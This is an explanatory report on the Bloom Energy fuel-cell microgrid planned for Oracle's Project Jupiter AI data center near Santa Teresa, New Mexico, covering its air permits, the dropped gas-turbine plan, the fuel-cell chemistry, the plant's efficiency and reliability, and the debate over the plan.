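# Bloom Energy fuel cells at Oracle's Project Jupiter data center campus in New Mexico

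## The announcement and the gas-turbine plan it replaced

Project Jupiter is an AI data center campus under construction near Santa Teresa, in Doña Ana County at the southern edge of New Mexico. BorderPlex Digital Assets started the project, and Oracle will rent the campus. The developers intend to generate the campus's electricity on site. On April 27, 2026, Oracle and BorderPlex announced that fuel cells from the California manufacturer Bloom Energy would supply all of that electricity. A fuel cell turns fuel and air into electricity through an electrochemical reaction, without burning the fuel. Bloom makes solid oxide fuel cells, which use a ceramic electrolyte and run at high temperature.

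Oracle (2026) announced that a single microgrid with up to 2.45 gigawatts (GW) of installed fuel cells would replace the gas turbines and diesel generators the developers had planned. It said the fuel cells would emit about 92% less nitrogen oxides than the turbine plan and use a "negligible" amount of water. Oracle also said it would pay all of the project's energy costs and that the campus would not affect residents' electricity rates or the stability of the grid. Aman Joshi, Bloom's chief commercial officer, expected the completed microgrid to be one of the largest at a data center in the United States.

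Oracle did not name the fuel. Reporters learned from the new air permit application, which the state received on the day of the announcement, that it is natural gas.

### Power, energy and a private grid

A microgrid is a local power system that can run on its own. Many microgrids also exchange electricity with the public grid, but this one would serve only the campus. Engineers call such a plant "behind the meter", meaning that it generates power on the customer's site and the electricity never passes through the utility's grid. Oracle's promise about electricity rates depends on this arrangement.

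Announcements of this kind give a plant's size in gigawatts, a unit of power, which is the rate at which the plant can produce electricity. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW). Energy is power multiplied by time, so a plant that runs at one megawatt for an hour produces one megawatt-hour (MWh). The New Mexico Environment Department's *New Source Review Permit* (2026), the draft air permit for the fuel cells, gives a capacity of 2,462 MW and a limit of 21,567,164 MWh a year.

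Generating 2,462 MW for all 8,760 hours of a year comes to almost exactly that limit, so the plant would reach it only if every fuel cell ran at its full rating all year. Operating output should stay below installed capacity, because the department requires the fuel cells to provide backup power as well as the everyday supply, which leaves some capacity spare. The pollution tonnages in the permit papers are also maximums for a plant at full load.

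### The companies

Oracle (2026) called itself the tenant in a letter to state regulators on March 2 and again on July 2 in its *New Mexico Environment Department Letter* (2026). Press reports identify OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as the intended user of the computing power, but Oracle did not mention OpenAI in the April announcement. One of these reports, the Albuquerque Journal's *Project Jupiter permit applications forecast massive carbon fuel use*, describes four data centers planned to support OpenAI.

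Oracle did not name its landlord in either the April announcement or the March letter. The most likely candidate is STACK Infrastructure, a data center developer backed by the investment manager Blue Owl. *Oracle revises plans for massive Project Jupiter data center to reduce emissions* (Kinsey, 2026) includes renderings of the campus that came from STACK. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Statement of Basis* (2026), its draft explanation of the permit, lists STACK among the companies associated with the project but does not give its role. This evidence is consistent with STACK being the developer and landlord but does not prove it.

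The power plant has a separate owner, Yucca Growth Infrastructure, which applied for the air permit. In *Startup, Shutdown, and Maintenance Emissions (SSM)* (2026), part of its application, the company proposes to build the plant and have Bloom run it. The state's draft permit also lists Yucca as owner and Bloom as operator. Bloom, which supplies the equipment, would therefore also have to keep it within its limits from day to day.

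Acoma LLC, the company that had applied to build the gas turbines, named Yucca as its parent company on the application form and listed both at the same address in Austin, Texas (Acoma, LLC, 2025). Yucca took over Acoma's place in the permit process. *Project Jupiter and the Yucca Growth Infrastructures Air Permit Application*, a report to the state by Elaine Cimino, an opponent of the permit, calls Yucca "formerly Acoma LLC" (Cimino, 2026). But the form shows that the two companies existed at the same time, which does not fit a simple change of name.

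In the April announcement, BorderPlex chairman Lanham Napier presented Project Jupiter as the realization of the company's vision for the county, and Oracle wrote that BorderPlex would "continue supporting" the project while it pursued others. That wording suggests that BorderPlex, the project's founder, was stepping back. In July, however, the New Mexico Environment Department still referred to BorderPlex as the applicant's parent company when it checked the applicant's enforcement record. If that is correct, BorderPlex's group would own the power plant on which Oracle's data center depends.

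The plant site is about 3.6 miles south of Santa Teresa. ConstructConnect's *Oracle Drops Gas-Turbine Plan for Its Massive Project Jupiter* lists the campus at around three million square feet. Trade reports such as Microgrid Knowledge's *Project Jupiter Ditches Gas Turbines for Fuel Cell Microgrid to Power AI* (2026) value the project at $165 billion. County commissioners approved industrial revenue bonds for the same amount in September 2025, and the figure is better read as an upper limit than as a construction budget.

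### Two gas plants for one campus

In November 2025, Acoma applied for permits for two gas-fired power plants, the East Microgrid and the West Microgrid, to supply the same campus. The applications totaled more than 2.8 GW, far more than the developers had disclosed. At the time of the bond vote, the Albuquerque Journal reported, the developers had spoken of 700 to 900 MW in a first phase and 1 GW at most. Stephen Fischmann, a former member of New Mexico's Public Regulation Commission, inferred that Acoma was requesting about 700 MW for each of the four data centers at once and would build the later stages if and when the buildings went up.

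Both plants would have used simple-cycle turbines, which compress air, burn gas in it and let the hot mixture expand through blades that turn a generator. The New Mexico Environment Department's notice for the East plant, *Air Quality Permit Application No. 10732* (2026), lists seven Siemens turbines of 244.5 MW each and two of 340.8 MW each. Its notice for the West plant, *Air Quality Permit Application No. 10734* (2026), lists 34 portable General Electric turbines, 20 portable Mitsubishi turbines and two emergency diesel generators. These are probably alternative sets of turbines, since the seven smaller Siemens turbines and the 34 General Electric ones make up the 41 that the Journal counted in Acoma's applications. Those 41 turbines have a combined rating of 2.83 GW.

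The notices of January 2026 contain these estimates, in US short tons of 2,000 pounds:

| Pollutant (tons a year) | East | West | Both plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 245.0 | 245.0 | 490.0 |
| Carbon monoxide | 245.0 | 245.0 | 490.0 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 67.8 | 136.0 | 203.8 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 106.1 | 95.0 | 201.1 |
| Fine particles (PM2.5) | 189.4 | 245.0 | 434.4 |
| Ammonia | 516.9 | 430.6 | 947.5 |

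Nitrogen oxides, or NOx, form when nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine in a hot flame. They harm the lungs and help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Acoma planned to treat the exhaust with selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia to convert NOx into nitrogen and water. Some of the ammonia escapes unreacted, which accounts for the largest figures in the table.

Oracle's figure of 92% fits these totals. The draft permit for the fuel cells allows 37.2 tons of NOx a year, 92.4% less than the turbines' limit of 490 tons. Both figures are permit limits, and the turbine figure already accounts for exhaust treatment.

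According to the Journal, Acoma's first filings projected 31.83 tons of sulfur dioxide at the East plant and 27.02 at the West. In December the state asked Acoma to document the sulfur content it had assumed for the East plant's fuel, and by January the combined estimate had more than tripled.

The January notices list each plant's greenhouse gas emissions only as "more than 75,000 tons" of carbon dioxide equivalent, a measure that adds up different gases according to their warming effect. David Baake, an environmental attorney critical of the project, put the plants' combined emissions at 12.7 million metric tons a year, or about 14 million short tons. Albuquerque, the state's largest city, emitted 5.8 million metric tons in 2017. Baake added that New Mexico had cut its emissions by 13.5 million metric tons between 2005 and 2024, so the two plants would have cancelled nearly all of that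 reduction.

### The 250-ton threshold and the charge of splitting

Acoma's NOx figures reflect a threshold in federal air rules. A new plant of this type that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year counts as a major source and faces a stricter review called Prevention of Significant Deterioration. The applicant must, among other things, commit to the best available pollution controls. New Mexico also has 180 days to decide on such an application, compared with 90 days for a plant below the threshold.

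A plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year can still avoid the review if its owner accepts a binding cap below that level. Regulators call such a plant a synthetic minor source. Acoma took this approach, reporting that the East plant could emit up to 521 tons of NOx a year and requesting a cap of 248.9 tons. It projected 249.97 tons a year for the West plant.

In a letter of December 17, *Incomplete Determination of Air Quality Permit Application No. 10732* (2025), the New Mexico Environment Department's permitting staff told Acoma that a cap 1.1 tons under the threshold was "not practically enforceable". They reasoned that 248.9 tons would affect the air just as 250 would, and noted that the nearby West plant would emit about the same amount. Acoma could propose a lower cap or submit to the federal review. It proposed 245 tons for each plant, 2% under the threshold. On January 22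 the department ruled both applications complete, classed each plant as a minor source and said it preliminarily intended to issue the permits by April 22.

Critics objected to splitting the project into two applications. Colin Cox, an attorney at the environmental group Center for Biological Diversity, told the Journal that the split avoided regulation, whatever the intention, and that a single application would have triggered additional review. Cox had seen the practice before in Texas. Maleena Light argued in a written comment to the state that Acoma had "improperly divided a single gas-fired power project" and should have to file one application for all of its pollution.

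BorderPlex answered that engineering requirements had determined the layout. The data center buildings had to be very close together, so the designers placed the power plants on the remaining land, at two locations about 1.25 miles apart. The state's Air Quality Bureau had already sided with the developers in correspondence attached to the applications, treating the plants as separate sources because their parcels did not touch, while acknowledging that both would power the same campus.

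Under the department's test, plants form a single source if they belong to the same industrial group, have a common owner or operator, and stand on contiguous or adjacent properties. Two gas plants with one applicant clearly share an industry and an owner, so the bureau's reading depended only on distance. BorderPlex's explanation for having two sites is plausible, but it doesn't address the caps, which Acoma chose and which together would have allowed almost twice the threshold. The critics were right about the effect of the division, whatever its motive. The applications were dropped before any hearing addressed whether the division was lawful.

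### Why the developers switched

Eight weeks before the announcement, Oracle was still campaigning for the turbines. In its March 2 letter, it urged the state to approve both permits, arguing that actual emissions would fall below the estimates because a permit application must assume the highest use on the hottest day. It also offered to fund projects elsewhere in the region that would cut NOx by at least 100 tons. Josh Pitcock, the Oracle vice president who signed the letter, made the same case publicly the next day in a blog post, *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico* (Pitcock, 2026). Both texts mentioned fuel cells only as a possible later addition, and the letter grouped them with solar, wind and geothermal power as "carbon free". Fuel cells that run on natural gas are not carbon free; the draft permit lists 8.8 million tons of CO2e a year.

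On March 24 the state's environment secretary, James Kenney, ordered a public hearing on the turbine plan's air permit applications after they had drawn more than 7,000 comments. His department moved its decision from April 22 to July 21 (Prokop, 2026, *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits*). Acoma welcomed the hearing and said it was still confident it would meet the requirements. Also in March, the State Land Office denied five applications connected with the project, including rights-of-way for its gas pipeline. In April, staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission protested the pipeline developer's filing because it lacked documents on historic preservation.

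On April 13 Bloom announced that Oracle intended to buy up to 2.8 GW of its fuel cells under a master services agreement, with 1.2 GW already under contract for projects across the United States. At its full 2.45 GW, Project Jupiter would use seven-eighths of the 2.8 GW. On April 27 the developers withdrew the turbine applications, and the state received the application for the fuel cells.

Oracle said it changed the plan in response to local concerns. In a July 1, 2026 post, *We’ve Overhauled Project Jupiter’s Power Plan*, the company called fuel cells the stronger solution for the community and the environment. It also expected them to offer a clearer path to complying with the Energy Transition Act, the New Mexico law that requires zero-emission power generation by 2045.

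ConstructConnect instead linked the reversal to the setbacks over the pipeline. That explanation is weak on its own, because the fuel cells need piped gas just as the turbines did. The air permit is a better explanation. In the draft permit for the fuel cells, carbon monoxide has the highest emissions of any pollutant that counts toward the 250-ton threshold, at 161.2 tons. One application could therefore cover the entire campus and still avoid the federal review, so the argument about splitting no longer applied. Oracle did not give this reason in April, but it did advertise the consolidation into "one single microgrid campus". Oracle may also have been responding sincerely to local opposition, which was one of the things that made the turbine permits slow and uncertain.

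### Timeline

- **September 2025:** County commissioners approve $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds.
- **November 17, 2025:** The Environment Department receives Acoma's applications for the East and West turbine plants.
- **December 17, 2025:** The department rules both applications incomplete.
- **January 22, 2026:** The department rules the revised applications complete.
- **March 24, 2026:** Kenney orders a public hearing on the turbine permits.
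- **April 27, 2026:** Oracle and BorderPlex announce the switch to fuel cells. The developers withdraw the turbine applications, and the state receives the new one.
- **May 6, 2026:** The federal Bureau of Land Management announces authorization of a right-of-way for the gas pipeline, roughly 16 miles long.
- **July 17, 2026:** D’Ammassa (2026), in *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*, reports a hearing date of October 19 for the fuel-cell permit.
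- **July 29, 2026:** The department completes its draft permit.
- **July 31, 2026:** The hearing moves forward to September 14, according to Bowling (2026), in *Project Jupiter air quality hearing moved to September*.
- **September 17, 2026:** The New Mexico Supreme Court lifts a stay on the permit and denies an environmental group's challenge, as Salas (2026), in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*, reports.
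- **October 19, 2026:** Gentin (2026), in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*, reports that construction of the microgrid has not begun.
- **November 5, 2026:** The state and the developers have asked to delay the hearing, and the finished buildings still have no power, according to Gentin (2026), in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*.

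## How the fuel-cell plant would work

Natural gas would reach Yucca's plant by pipeline, pass through filters that remove sulfur, and react with oxygen inside millions of thin ceramic cells. The cells would produce direct current, which inverters would convert into the alternating current that the campus needs. The plant would have no turbines, boilers or diesel engines.

### Cleaning the gas

Natural gas is mostly methane (CH₄), with small amounts of other hydrocarbons, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and sulfur compounds. The sulfur must be removed first because it binds to the metal catalyst in a fuel cell, usually nickel, and blocks the sites where the fuel would react. Even a small concentration gradually disables the cell.

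Yucca Growth Infrastructure plans about 95 desulfurization units. Each has two vessels filled with an adsorbent, a material that captures sulfur compounds on its surface. Gas flows through the first vessel, and the second catches any sulfur compounds that get past it. Crews can replace the adsorbent in one vessel while the other keeps cleaning the gas. Yucca expects replacements about once every two years. Each unit would serve an average of about 24 clusters, the groups of Energy Servers that share an exhaust stack. Starting up all 95 units would vent 780,900 cubic feet of gas, about as much as the whole plant could consume in three minutes at full load.

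The New Mexico Environment Department's draft permit allows up to 0.75 grains of sulfur per 100 cubic feet of gas, the same limit as in the pipeline tariff that Yucca attached to its application. At that limit, a year's gas at full load would contain about 73 tons of sulfur. The department expects the stacks to emit about 0.04 tons of sulfur a year, in the form of sulfur dioxide. The adsorbent would therefore have to capture more than 99.9% of the sulfur if the gas were at the limit, although pipeline gas usually contains less than a tariff allows.

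The operator would have to sample the cleaned gas at 5% or more of the units each year. At five units a year, sampling every unit once would take 19 years, and each unit's adsorbent would be replaced about nine times between samples. Oracle promises in *Setting the record straight on fuel cells and toxic chemicals* (2026) to transport and dispose of the used adsorbent lawfully.

### The reactions inside a cell

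Each cell is a solid ceramic electrolyte with an electrode coated onto each face. Fuel flows along one electrode, the anode, and air flows along the other, the cathode. At 700–900 °C the ceramic lets oxygen ions through but blocks gases and electrons.

Yucca describes the process in words; the equations below put it in standard chemical notation. The cleaned gas first mixes with steam. On the hot anode, methane and steam turn into carbon monoxide and hydrogen, a step called reforming:

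CH₄ + H₂O → CO + 3H₂

In its statement of basis, the New Mexico Environment Department identifies Bloom's method as direct internal reforming, meaning that it happens in the cell itself and not in a separate reactor. Reforming absorbs heat, while the cell's other reactions release it, so the arrangement puts waste heat to use and helps to cool the cell. Some of the carbon monoxide reacts with more steam and produces additional hydrogen:

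CO + H₂O → CO₂ + H₂

On the air side, oxygen molecules pick up electrons and become ions:

O₂ + 4e⁻ → 2O²⁻

There is very little free oxygen on the fuel side, so the ions migrate through the ceramic toward it. There they react with the hydrogen and the remaining carbon monoxide:

H₂ + O²⁻ → H₂O + 2e⁻

CO + O²⁻ → CO₂ + 2e⁻

These reactions release electrons, which cannot return through the ceramic. They can reach the cathode only through an external circuit, and their flow through that circuit is the electric current. Each molecule of methane supplies eight electrons. Adding up all the steps gives:

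CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O

This is also the equation for burning methane, but a flame first turns all of the energy into heat, and a turbine can convert only part of that heat into motion. A fuel cell turns much of the energy directly into current.

The overall reaction produces two molecules of water for every molecule of methane, and the system recycles some of that water as steam for reforming. According to Yucca, the system therefore needs outside water only at startup.

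### Why the exhaust has little NOx but plenty of carbon dioxide

NOx forms quickly only at flame temperatures, roughly 1,500 °C and above. The cells run far below that, and the ceramic keeps the nitrogen in the air away from most of the fuel. Bloom Energy gives a rate of 0.003 pounds of NOx per megawatt-hour in its product brochure. The yearly limits in the draft permit allow about 15% more NOx and carbon monoxide than Bloom's rates imply.

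The plant would still emit some pollution, partly because fuel cells never use all the fuel that passes through them. Solid oxide systems usually oxidize the leftover fuel with hot air downstream of the cells, and this probably produces some of the NOx.

Bloom writes in Oracle's *Powering AI Data Centers* (2026) that its process "avoids combustion altogether", meaning that the fuel reacts without a flame. The fuel still oxidizes, so the New Mexico Environment Department applies the state's smoke rule for "stationary combustion equipment" to every cluster. The rule covers any stationary device that oxidizes a solid, liquid or gas.

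The carbon dioxide comes from the methane in the equation above, which has one carbon atom per molecule. Nearly all of that carbon leaves the fuel cell as carbon dioxide, as it would leave a gas turbine, so the two produce about the same amount per unit of gas. The fuel cell's carbon dioxide is more concentrated. Once dried, the exhaust from the anode is about 95% carbon dioxide, while a turbine's exhaust contains only a few percent because it is mostly nitrogen from the air. Without carbon capture, a plant using a given fuel can lower its carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour only by becoming more efficient.

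### Other fuels

Bloom says the Energy Server can run on natural gas, biogas, blends of natural gas and hydrogen, or hydrogen alone. Biogas is mostly methane, so the reactions would be the same. Pure hydrogen would need no reforming and would leave only water. However, Bloom's technical table for the 325-kilowatt (kW) model lists natural gas as the fuel and refers customers to the company for information on the other fuels.

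The draft permit allows only natural gas. Switching to hydrogen or biogas would require a permit change and a supply large enough for the campus.

### From a single cell to 2,462 megawatts

A single cell produces a volt or less, so Bloom connects many cells into stacks and installs the stacks in power modules, each with hundreds of cells. A 325 kW Energy Server has six power modules, which generate about 54 kW each. It also has a fuel-processing module, which receives the gas and removes remaining impurities, and an inverter module.

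| Level | Average or rated output | Approximate number at full build-out |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | A few watts to a few hundred watts | Millions |
| Power module | 54 kW | 45,000 |
| Energy Server | 325 kW; a minority 260 kW | 7,600–8,400 |
| Cluster | 1.08 MW on average | 2,275 at most |
| Whole plant | 2,462 MW | 1 |

The draft permit sets only the number of clusters and the total capacity; the other counts are estimates based on the servers' ratings. The plant would need about 7,600 servers if each produced 325 kW. The application says a minority would be 260 kW servers, so the total could be at most about 8,400. Three or four servers would therefore share a typical stack. Stacks must rise at least 30 feet above the ground.

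A 325 kW server is about 29 feet long, 4 feet wide and 8 feet high, including the frame it arrives on. Placed side by side, the servers alone would cover 22 to 25 acres. The boundary coordinates in the draft permit enclose about 300 acres, leaving most of the site for access lanes, desulfurization units, electrical equipment and open ground.

Bloom usually assembles each server at the factory on a frame that already holds the cables and pipes. Crews then place it, connect it to the gas and electrical systems, and heat it up. The plant could therefore start with some of its servers and expand as the data center buildings open, an advantage Bloom stresses in its article for Oracle. The gas pipeline and much of the shared electrical system would still have to be ready before the first server could supply the campus.

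### The fuel limit and the plant's efficiency

The draft permit limits the plant to 136,782 million cubic feet of gas a year, or about 375 million cubic feet a day. Dividing the yearly fuel limit by the output limit of 21.57 million MWh gives 6.34 cubic feet of gas per kilowatt-hour.

Converting this into an efficiency requires the heating value of the gas, the energy released when a cubic foot burns. Engineers in the United States measure it in British thermal units (Btu), and one kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 Btu. With typical pipeline gas of about 1,030 Btu per cubic foot, the plant would use 6,530 Btu for each kilowatt-hour, so its efficiency would be 3,412 divided by 6,530, or 52%. The result changes with the gas, and the tariff in the application of Yucca Growth Infrastructure allows a fairly wide range:

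| Heating value (Btu per cubic foot) | Efficiency implied by the permit limits |
|---|---|
| 970 (tariff minimum) | 55.5% |
| 1,030 (typical gas) | 52.2% |
| 1,110 (tariff maximum) | 48.5% |

All three results use the higher heating value, which includes the heat recoverable by condensing the water vapor in the exhaust. Manufacturers often prefer the lower heating value, which excludes that heat. For natural gas, the lower value is about 10% smaller, so the same machine appears more efficient. An efficiency of 54% based on the lower value is equivalent to about 49% based on the higher.

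Bloom advertises an average lifetime electrical efficiency of 54% but does not state whether it used the higher or lower heating value. It also says its fuel cells use 5,811 to 7,127 Btu of fuel per kilowatt-hour, and specifies the higher heating value for that range, which corresponds to efficiencies of 59% to 48%.

As a second check, the greenhouse gas total in the draft permit works out to 818 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent per megawatt-hour. Bloom's specifications imply about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million Btu of gas, so the permit total corresponds to about 7,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, or an efficiency of 49%. Both permit figures would fit gas of about 1,100 Btu per cubic foot, near the top of the tariff range, and would also fit Bloom's 54% if the company calculated it using the lower heating value. The best estimate of the plant's efficiency is therefore 49% to 52%,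 and the permit seems more likely to be based on the lower end.

A modern combined-cycle plant would be somewhat more efficient. It uses the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. Manufacturers rate the best plants above 60% by the lower heating value, or roughly 55% or more by the higher heating value, for large units running near full load.

Acoma's simple-cycle turbines had no steam stage. Baake's estimate of their greenhouse gas emissions implies an efficiency of about 35%, assuming they ran at full power all year. Fuel cells would therefore use much less gas per megawatt-hour than the turbines in the developers' earlier plan, but no less than the best conventional plant of similar size.

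Bloom also advertises a combined efficiency of more than 90% for customers who use the waste heat for heating, industrial processes or cooling. The application for Project Jupiter covers only electricity. At an efficiency of around 50%, the plant would produce about as much waste heat as electricity.

The New Mexico Environment Department would use meters to monitor both limits. One meter would measure the gas entering the site, with an error of no more than 2%, and each Energy Server would have its own electricity meter. At least 98% of the gas entering the site would have to reach the fuel cells, and the operator would have to count the rest as vented. A loss of 2% would be hard to detect, since each of the two flow measurements could be off by as much as 2%.

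### Installed capacity, operating output and the October cap

Yucca's application assumed that all 2,462 MW of installed capacity would run at full load all year, leaving no unit in reserve. A plant without other backup could not safely operate that way.

In mid-October 2026, Oracle and Yucca proposed a permit condition that would limit the plant's operating output. According to Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%, Including Greenhouse Gases*, the cap would cut projected emissions of most pollutants by about 35% and those of greenhouse gases from about 8.8 million to 5.7 million tons a year. Oracle did not give the cap in megawatts.

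The draft permit calculates most pollutants by multiplying an emission rate by the megawatt-hours generated, so a 35% cut in emissions corresponds to a 35% cut in output. That puts the estimated output at about 1,600 MW, down from 2,462 MW. The greenhouse gas figures imply about 1,590 MW. At 1,600 MW, the plant would use about 240 million cubic feet of gas a day and have about 860 MW in reserve, equivalent to roughly 800 clusters.

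This estimate assumes that the applicant kept the same emission rates and installed capacity. Oracle wrote that the change would add no new types of equipment, and the uniform cut across pollutants suggests simple scaling. The New Mexico Environment Department (2026) lists permit records dated as late as October 27 but no draft permit dated after July 29, so the higher limits remained in its latest listed draft.

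Oracle also said that the cap would not reduce the data center's planned computing capacity or its availability to customers. If so, the cap mostly removes output that the campus would not need in normal operation, and gas use on an ordinary day might hardly change. The permit would more closely match how the plant would run, and the cap would prevent the operator from later using the reserve to serve a larger load.

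The draft permit limits megawatt-hours over a year, so high output in one month could balance low output in another. Oracle described the new condition as a limit on megawatts. If that limit applies at every moment, output would have to stay under it even during a brief surge in demand.

### Backup power without diesel generators

Data centers usually draw power from the grid and keep diesel generators for outages. The draft permit allows only fuel cells to provide electricity at the Jupiter power plant, which rules out diesel generators there. In a reply quoted by the New Mexico Environment Department, the applicant said it expected the data center to need no additional backup generation, though its wording left open additional backup from a connection to the public grid.

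Solid oxide cells take hours to heat from cold, because rapid heating can crack the ceramic. A cold spare would be little help in a sudden failure, so the reserve units would have to stay hot. The simplest way to keep them hot is to run all the units at partial load. At a plant output of 1,600 MW, the average unit would run at about 65% of its rating. If some units stopped, the others could increase their output to make up the loss.

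The plant is well protected against the failure of individual units. The draft permit requires pressure and temperature sensors in every unit, and automatic controls that shut down and isolate a unit when its readings leave the permitted range. Losing one fuel-cell server would remove about 0.01% of the plant's capacity. Even if 1% of the servers were out of service, the plant would lose about 25 MW, far less than its estimated 860 MW reserve.

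Failures that affect many units at once are a greater risk. All the fuel cells depend on the same gas supply, so a pipeline outage could stop the main and reserve units together. Diesel generators avoid this problem because their fuel is stored on site. Faults in shared switchgear or control software could also disable large groups of servers, no matter how many spare fuel cells there were.

Heat could also affect many units at once. Bloom rates the server for outdoor temperatures up to 45 °C. Summer afternoons in southern New Mexico can come within a few degrees of that, and thousands of units releasing heat close together could warm the air around them further. The spacing of the clusters and the airflow between them would affect reliability.

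### Following the swings of AI computing

A plant without a grid connection must match its output to demand at every moment. Training large AI models makes this difficult because thousands of chips often calculate at the same time and then all pause to exchange results. Their combined demand for power can jump or drop within a fraction of a second.

A fuel cell can change its current almost instantly, but its fuel supply and temperature respond more slowly. If the current rises before enough fuel arrives, parts of the anode can run short of fuel and begin to oxidize, which damages them. If demand suddenly falls, the cell has more fuel than it can use and its temperature shifts. Designers usually add batteries or capacitors to absorb the fastest changes while the fuel cells adjust. Operators can also smooth the computing load, for example by keeping chips busy during pauses, though this wastes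 some energy.

Bloom Energy offers several ways to connect its fuel-cell servers. In the "primary power" arrangement, the servers run alongside the utility grid, which can absorb sudden changes in the customer's demand, and go into standby if the grid fails. In two microgrid arrangements, the servers normally run alongside the grid and take over selected loads during an outage. The off-grid arrangement is the closest to the plan for Project Jupiter, and it is the only one in which the servers follow the site's demand entirely on their own.

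Bloom does not specify in its brochure how quickly off-grid fuel-cell servers can raise or lower their output. The company says there is no technical limit on the size of an installation, but it is describing primary power, where a grid is available. The chemistry does not prevent thousands of servers from working together, but their electronics and controls must keep voltage and frequency stable while the load swings, which becomes harder as the number of inverters grows.

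The draft permit does not describe a battery system. Under its terms, "only fuel cells/modules can generate and provide power" at the plant, which, read literally, could bar the operator from using batteries there to supply the campus. This restriction on the power plant would not cover batteries inside the data center buildings, where many data centers already have them. The developers would need to explain where the fast-acting storage would go, or how the plant could operate without it.

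### How the cells age

Solid oxide cells lose performance as they run. Particles in the electrodes grow coarser, leaving less surface for reactions. Impurities also collect, and electrical contacts deteriorate. These changes lower the cell's voltage, so the cell needs more fuel to deliver the same power and turns more of the fuel's energy into heat.

Bloom's published range runs from 5,811 to 7,127 Btu of gas per kilowatt-hour, an increase of about 23%. Bloom does not say that the two figures describe new and old cells, but ageing most likely explains much of the difference. The use of an "average lifetime" efficiency also implies that performance changes over time.

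Yucca Growth Infrastructure expects crews to replace each power module about once every five years while the rest of the system keeps running. With about 45,000 modules on site, crews would replace about 9,000 a year, or 25 a day. Over a twenty-year operating life, they would replace the full set three times.

The installation and replacement schedule would also affect the plant's average efficiency. If Bloom installed most of the fuel-cell servers within a short period, they would age together, and gas use per megawatt-hour would rise until the first large round of replacements. Spreading out construction or replacements would mix old and new modules and keep average efficiency steadier. With spare servers, the operator could take units out of service for replacement without reducing the supply to the campus.

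Under the July draft, the fuel limit could become the stricter of the two yearly limits as the servers age. If every server had fallen to the lowest efficiency in Bloom's range and the gas contained 1,030 Btu per cubic foot, the plant would use up its yearly gas allowance at an average output of about 2,260 MW, some 200 MW below its installed capacity. At 1,600 MW, it would stay well within the allowance.

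The New Mexico Environment Department accounts for ageing in its testing rules. After the initial tests, the operator would have to test 1% of the clusters each year, or about 23 at full build-out, starting with the least efficient ones not yet tested. This order is sensible because older cells are more likely to show problems. But if the initial tests and the first year of periodic tests showed emissions at least 25% below the expected rates, the requirement could fall to two clusters a year for each group that started up in the same year. The state would then know little about how emissions changed across the plant as thousands of modules aged.

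### Bloom's operating record

Bloom has sold Energy Servers since 2008. In a 2025 brochure, the company reported more than 1.4 GW deployed worldwide at data centers, factories, hospitals, shops and other sites. Project Jupiter's 2,462 MW would be about 1.75 times that total, and even its estimated operating output of 1,600 MW would exceed it.

Bloom reports very high reliability. Its entry in an equipment catalogue run by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center, lists availability above 99.9% across its fleet, which means an average fuel-cell unit would be unavailable for just under nine hours a year at most. Bloom's brochure claims uptime of up to 99.998%, or about ten and a half minutes of downtime a year in the best case. Both figures come from Bloom, including the one in the laboratory's catalogue.

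Such percentages are weak evidence about the risks particular to this plant. A fleet average covers many sites, most with different gas lines and loads, so one site's failure barely changes it. At Project Jupiter, a single gas interruption could affect every fuel-cell unit. Part of the record also comes from sites connected to the public grid, so it cannot show how well thousands of units would handle AI computing's swings in power demand without a grid. Independent measurements of hourly output and downtime at Bloom's largest off-grid sites would be much stronger evidence.

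Bloom's entry in the catalogue also lists service contracts of 5 to 20 years with guarantees of efficiency and output. Such guarantees would give Bloom a financial reason to replace ageing modules on time and protect the customer from part of the cost of poor performance, but they would not provide electricity during an outage.

Project Jupiter is no longer the largest proposed Bloom plant. SpaceX is seeking an air permit for 4 GW of Bloom fuel cells at a planned supercomputing center in Texas, according to *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells to Power Planned Starbase* (Walton, 2026), published on December 1. The proposal shows that a second large customer finds the design attractive, but it adds no operating experience at this scale.

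## The arguments for and against the plan

Few opponents deny that the fuel cells would emit less NOx than the gas turbines they replaced, and Oracle does not deny that they would run on fossil fuel. The two sides disagree mainly about what to compare the plant with. Oracle and its partners compare it with the turbines or with a data center powered by the public grid, while opponents compare it with solar power or with no data center at all.

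### The supporters' case

Oracle says it will pay for its own power plant, so that other electricity customers don't bear the cost of supplying the campus. The campus's estimated demand is 1,600 MW, more than half the size of the local utility's grid. Wallack's *Issues with Air Permit*, a public comment against the project, puts that grid, run by El Paso Electric, at about 2,900 MW. A utility taking on such a large customer would have to build power plants and lines, and its other customers could end up sharing the cost.

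The campus would still have a small connection to the grid. Julia Robin, who heads infrastructure planning at Oracle's cloud business, described it in Oracle's July 1 post as a "residential-scale substation" that would supply the office building and help to start and test equipment. It could also provide limited backup in an emergency. Robin also offered to sell the plant's surplus power to the region. There would be little to sell if the output cap proposed in October is close to the campus's own needs, and selling to the region would require a much larger connection.

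In its July 2 letter to the state, Oracle said it expected the fuel cells to cut NOx emissions by 92%, particulate matter by 83%, carbon monoxide by 67% and volatile organic compounds by 38% compared with the turbines in the January applications, but carbon dioxide by only 21%. The largest cuts are in pollutants that affect people nearby, and Oracle's main argument is about local air quality.

Its climate case is more modest. Robin argued that natural gas is available and reliable now, that it already fuels nearly 40% of the US grid, and that Bloom's cells could switch to hydrogen or biogas if those fuels become commercially viable. Robin also said the design suits carbon capture better than combustion does. In September Oracle also promised to match all of the site's energy with carbon-free energy. It asked developers to propose 2 GW of new carbon-free generation and offered up to $1 million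 for carbon-capture research in New Mexico, according to KRWG's *Oracle representatives update Doña Ana County Board of Commissioners on Project Jupiter* (2026).

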